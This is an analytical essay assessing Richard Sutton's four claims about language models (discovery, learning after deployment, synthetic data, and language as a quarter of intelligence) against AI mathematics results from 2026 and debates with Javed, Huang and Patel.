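Sutton makes four main claims about language models: learning from examples can't lead to discoveries, the models stop learning once they are in use, artificial data can't replace experience, and language is only about a quarter of intelligence. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so his claim about discovery now holds only in a narrow form that probably doesn't apply to the leading models. His claim that models stop learning once they are in use has held up better, although Javed himself has accepted exceptions to it.

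### The speech on discovery

In June 2026, a few weeks before the announcement of Oak Lab, Sutton retold an old joke in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech for a meeting on AI in science and mathematics. In the joke, a reviewer calls a researcher's work both novel and good, but adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. Sutton said this also describes generative AI, which includes language models and the programs that make images and videos.

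He argues that the output of such a program comes partly from its training data and partly from chance. The part from the data is good because people or nature produced the data, but the new part comes from chance, and nothing makes it good. In answers to factual questions, people call the new part a hallucination.

According to Sutton, discovery takes three steps: variation, evaluation and selective retention. Evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning all work this way. Generative AI produces variation, but he said its training on examples leaves it "no way at runtime to evaluate what it generates". Sometimes a person evaluates the output, for instance by asking for ten pictures and keeping the best. In other cases the system has a clear goal, such as checkmate or a valid proof.

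The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* points out that Sutton's claim covers only "ordinary" generative AI, and that language models with search, proof checkers or reinforcement learning may fall outside it. Sutton named several systems that he thinks make discoveries, including the Go program AlphaGo, the protein program AlphaFold and the coding assistant Claude Code. He also said that developers had augmented some language models enough to make them more than generative AI. He ended by urging scientists to share their goals with AI systems so that the systems could participate fully in research.

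Even the narrow claim leaves out generalization, because Sutton treats data and chance as the only two sources of output. A model that has learned addition from examples can add two 20-digit numbers that nobody has added before, and its answer is correct because of the training. Sutton would hardly call this a discovery, but it shows that an output can be both novel and good.

Examples can also teach a model to evaluate work. Human writing includes book reviews, corrected homework and arguments about where a proof fails. A model in use can criticize its own draft by imitating such writing. That criticism may be unreliable, but it makes "no way" too strong a claim.

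AlphaFold is an awkward example for Sutton because DeepMind trained it mainly by supervised learning, which he said could not lead to discovery. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and it predicts the structures of other proteins and estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is. Sutton could reply that the discoveries belong to the biologists who use the predictions, but then AlphaFold doesn't belong on his list.

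### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest evidence against a broad version of the claim comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. The best arrangement known until 2026, a rescaled grid, gives about:

n^(1 + C / log log n)

C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this holds for every arrangement.

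On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, a subject few people had expected to be relevant to the problem.

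In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis on 20 November. djbinder considers the leading AI systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems.

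These results are clearly good, so the remaining question is how novel they are. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said of the unit distance proof that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The proof used tools familiar to specialists, and only their use on this problem was new. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thought AI had an edge because it can work through more treacherous mathematics for longer without getting overwhelmed.

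Others saw more originality in the October papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found a favorite construction of his in the solutions to two completely different problems, and he calls these solutions "deeply creative". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers and expects mathematicians to find further uses for these ideas once they understand them.

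Sutton can't easily dismiss a proof for combining old tools, because he counts AlphaGo's move 37 as a discovery, and that was an ordinary legal move in a place where experts would not have played. Only about a fifth of the October results are counterexamples, so the model didn't succeed mainly by finding odd cases that break a rule.

### Where did the evaluation come from?

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. With nobody choosing between its drafts, the agent had to evaluate its own work at run time, recognizing which ideas were leading to a proof, dropping approaches that were failing, and deciding when it was finished.

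The models probably relied heavily on their own judgment of informal arguments. A proof checker could in principle have done the evaluating instead. Lean, the best known, verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, but only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean version. For an earlier set of ten problems, the model wrote the formal versions after it had found the arguments, according to OpenAI's statement in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

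That judgment was good but not perfect. Leech and colleagues noted that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 within four days of the October release, which they consider normal for research mathematics. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain how it separated the 372 problems from the roughly 3,600 others, so people may have done some of the evaluating by sorting out the failures.

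Sutton's best reply is that the models learned to evaluate through reinforcement learning, and he may well be right. OpenAI didn't say in its two announcements how much reinforcement learning it used, but the unit distance proof came from what it calls a "general-purpose reasoning model". When it introduced o1, its first such model, in 2024, it said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and gets a reward for correct answers. That counts as discovery under Sutton's definition, even though it happens before the model is released.

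Researchers dispute how much credit reinforcement learning deserves. Skeptics think it teaches a model almost nothing new and mostly raises the chance of answers the model could already give, though rarely. Even if they are right, raising that chance matters. If a model would find a proof once in a billion attempts, in practice nobody will see it. Training that raises the chance to one in ten has done the selecting that Sutton considers essential.

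But these models were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which is presumably where they learned algebraic number theory. No system that learned from reward alone is known to have done anything comparable in mathematics. The results therefore support Sutton's belief in reinforcement learning much more than his hope for agents that start with no knowledge.

### Mathematics has known rules

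Sutton also has an answer that doesn't depend on how developers trained the models. He told Sequoia Capital that AI can do mathematics, just as it can play Go, because the rules are known. In the everyday world, an agent first has to learn what its actions lead to.

This limits what the 2026 results show. A model can think about prime numbers for three hours without observing anything, but it can't find out by thinking alone whether a drug works or a customer will be annoyed. The Decoder likewise treats it as an open question how far AI discovery can extend beyond games, programming and other tasks with a clear test.

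Knowing the rules is still only a small part of mathematics. The rules allow infinitely many next steps, nearly all of them useless, and mathematicians knew the rules for the 80 years they failed to settle Erdős's conjecture. Javed said on the podcast that the skill of forming new abstractions and planning with them is "totally missing" from current systems. The paper on the zeta function includes a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers that survive a series of exclusions, and uses it in a 199-page argument. It is hard to see how a system without any such skill could have written that argument.

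### Do models learn while people use them?

Sutton finds it strange to expect PhD-level expertise from a program whose weights "never change" once it is in use. Carmack similarly wrote in 2025 that such models can "know everything without learning anything".

Sequoia's Sonya Huang objected that chatbots learn within a conversation and store memories about their users. If a commuter tells a chatbot that rain adds ten minutes to the drive, the chatbot can use this for the rest of the conversation. It can still use it next month if its software saves the sentence and inserts it into later conversations. Unlike changing the weights, storing a simple fact this way works immediately and can't damage other knowledge. It is less suitable for a skill that nobody can fully put into words, such as steering on ice.

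Huang suggested that skills everyone needs could go into the weights, and personal knowledge into stored text. Javed and Sutton want the weights to keep changing as well. Sutton's reason was that training a language model generates and structures many new concepts. This happens through changes to the weights, and he doesn't want it to happen only once.

This implies that a model with fixed weights can only rearrange concepts it already has. Mathematics is a partial counterexample, because a model, like a mathematician, can define a new object on one page and reason about it a hundred pages later. It is much less clear whether this would work for seeing or moving, where concepts are harder to write down.

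Some products also update their models' weights. Javed accepted Cursor's coding models, Tab and Composer, as examples, but objected that updates pooled across users can't teach one person's copy something specific. Cursor's method shows that a product can learn while people use it, so his objection is about efficiency and control. A developer could also train a small set of extra weights for one customer without changing the main network. But that normally takes a batch of examples, and Javed wants a model that can learn from a single event without forgetting other things.

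The disagreement is smaller than Sutton's tone suggests. Javed doesn't object to training a model on as much human data as its developers like. He said "the only point with the big disagreement" is that developers don't let the model learn afterwards. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that he only seems hostile to prior knowledge because everyone else dismisses learning.

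The 2026 proofs don't settle the matter, because most of them took only hours and the model could probably keep what it needed within one session. A project that lasts for years needs a way to build on earlier results. The October papers show one way to do this without changing any weights. Four of them cite the new result on the zeta function. Another proves that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions, and its proof depends on two other new results from the same release. The papers preserved what the model had found, as journals do for people, which is a form of selective retention outside the network.

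The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued with Sutton about several of these points in a September 2025 interview. Patel thought imitating people could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed because he thought a model that only predicts text has no real goal, and therefore no standard for judging an answer right or wrong.

In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the new forecast is the progress in mathematics. The forecast is about the speed of progress, so it doesn't refute Sutton's view that agents need to keep learning. But if Patel is right, language models may soon be able to work on continual learning and could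 help invent the kind of agent that Sutton expects to surpass them.

### Synthetic data and simulators

Sutton now describes language models as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They made it possible to use far more computing power, but they depend on human writing, and the internet has a finite amount of it. Developers therefore also train on synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "a big mistake". He argued that a small program can only generate a small world, which will leave out things like the friction and wear in a robot's motors.

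That objection applies only where the program is an approximation. AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself. Those games were artificial, but they followed the exact rules of chess and Go, and Sutton welcomed the result. A proof that Lean has checked is just as valid if a machine wrote it. Nobody has exact rules for a robot's motors or another person's thoughts, so his objection is much stronger there.

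Javed worried instead that people have to decide what makes synthetic data good. Huang suggested that developers could measure how much a model improves with each dataset. Javed replied by asking who would generate the data if the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic all went on vacation. He gave the example of a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. An expert would have to understand the problem before simulating it, while a drone that learns from experience could work it out by flying around.

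Huang's suggestion is better than this answer implies. A program could generate many datasets, train a small model on each and keep the best, which would be variation, evaluation and selective retention. The difficulty is measurement, because someone eventually has to fly a real bat-like drone to find out which dataset produces the best one.

Self-driving cars are the best practical example against Sutton and Javed. Huang said many of the newest companies train their systems mainly in simulation, then adjust them for real roads, and that this has been very effective. Javed replied that engineers must have built the simulator, found it differed too much from reality, corrected it and tried again, probably several times. He asked why the agent couldn't do this itself. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen when the car drives on real roads.

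In his reply, Javed accepts that the method works but objects to the labor it takes. Whether the labor is worthwhile depends on how many machines will use the result. A company that plans to run thousands of similar cars can afford a large team to improve one simulator, but nobody will pay for such a team to simulate one family's kitchen.

In experiments with game-playing robots, simulation worked when someone had corrected it, which fits this view. In the *Breakout* study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent trained in an unmodified simulator played almost at random on the physical version. The developer who measured his robot's delays and built them into a simulated *Pong* got a robot that could win the real game.

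That someone could be a coding agent. Sutton himself counts Claude Code among the systems capable of discovery. An agent could write a simulator, compare the simulator's predictions with recordings from a real robot and fix the errors. This would meet Javed's condition that agents make their own simulators, though in a very different way from OaK. The agent would still need experience, in the form of real recordings, but it could store what it learned as program code without changing its weights.

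### A quarter of intelligence

Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" on the podcast. He is frustrated that people treat them as the whole of AI instead of celebrating them as progress on one part of it. He estimated that the skillful use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

He didn't say how he arrived at the figure, and there is no accepted method for calculating it. The share of human activities that require language depends on which activities are counted. People need language for much of their office work, but for hardly any of what they do while walking across a crowded room.

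Sutton thinks people differ from other animals only in degree, and he admires how squirrels get into bird feeders whatever obstacles people put in their way. If a squirrel has most of what makes up intelligence, language may account for even less than a quarter of it. When Huang pointed out that squirrels can't prove theorems, Sutton replied that some things people consider very intelligent are easy for computers, while seeing and moving are hard. This old observation, called Moravec's paradox, helps explain why AI succeeded at mathematics so early, but it doesn't show that proving theorems takes less intelligence than getting into a bird feeder.

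A percentage also assumes that abilities add up. They may instead depend on one another, like a car's engine and wheels, which can't each be credited with a share of the car's speed. Language helps people plan, remember and learn from one another, so part of its value comes from improving other abilities.

A more useful test would measure how much training on language improves a system at other things. If a model trained on a large amount of text learned to control an unfamiliar robot much faster than an otherwise identical model trained on none, language would be contributing to abilities beyond language itself. If the text made no difference, Sutton's picture of language as one limited part of intelligence would look much more accurate.
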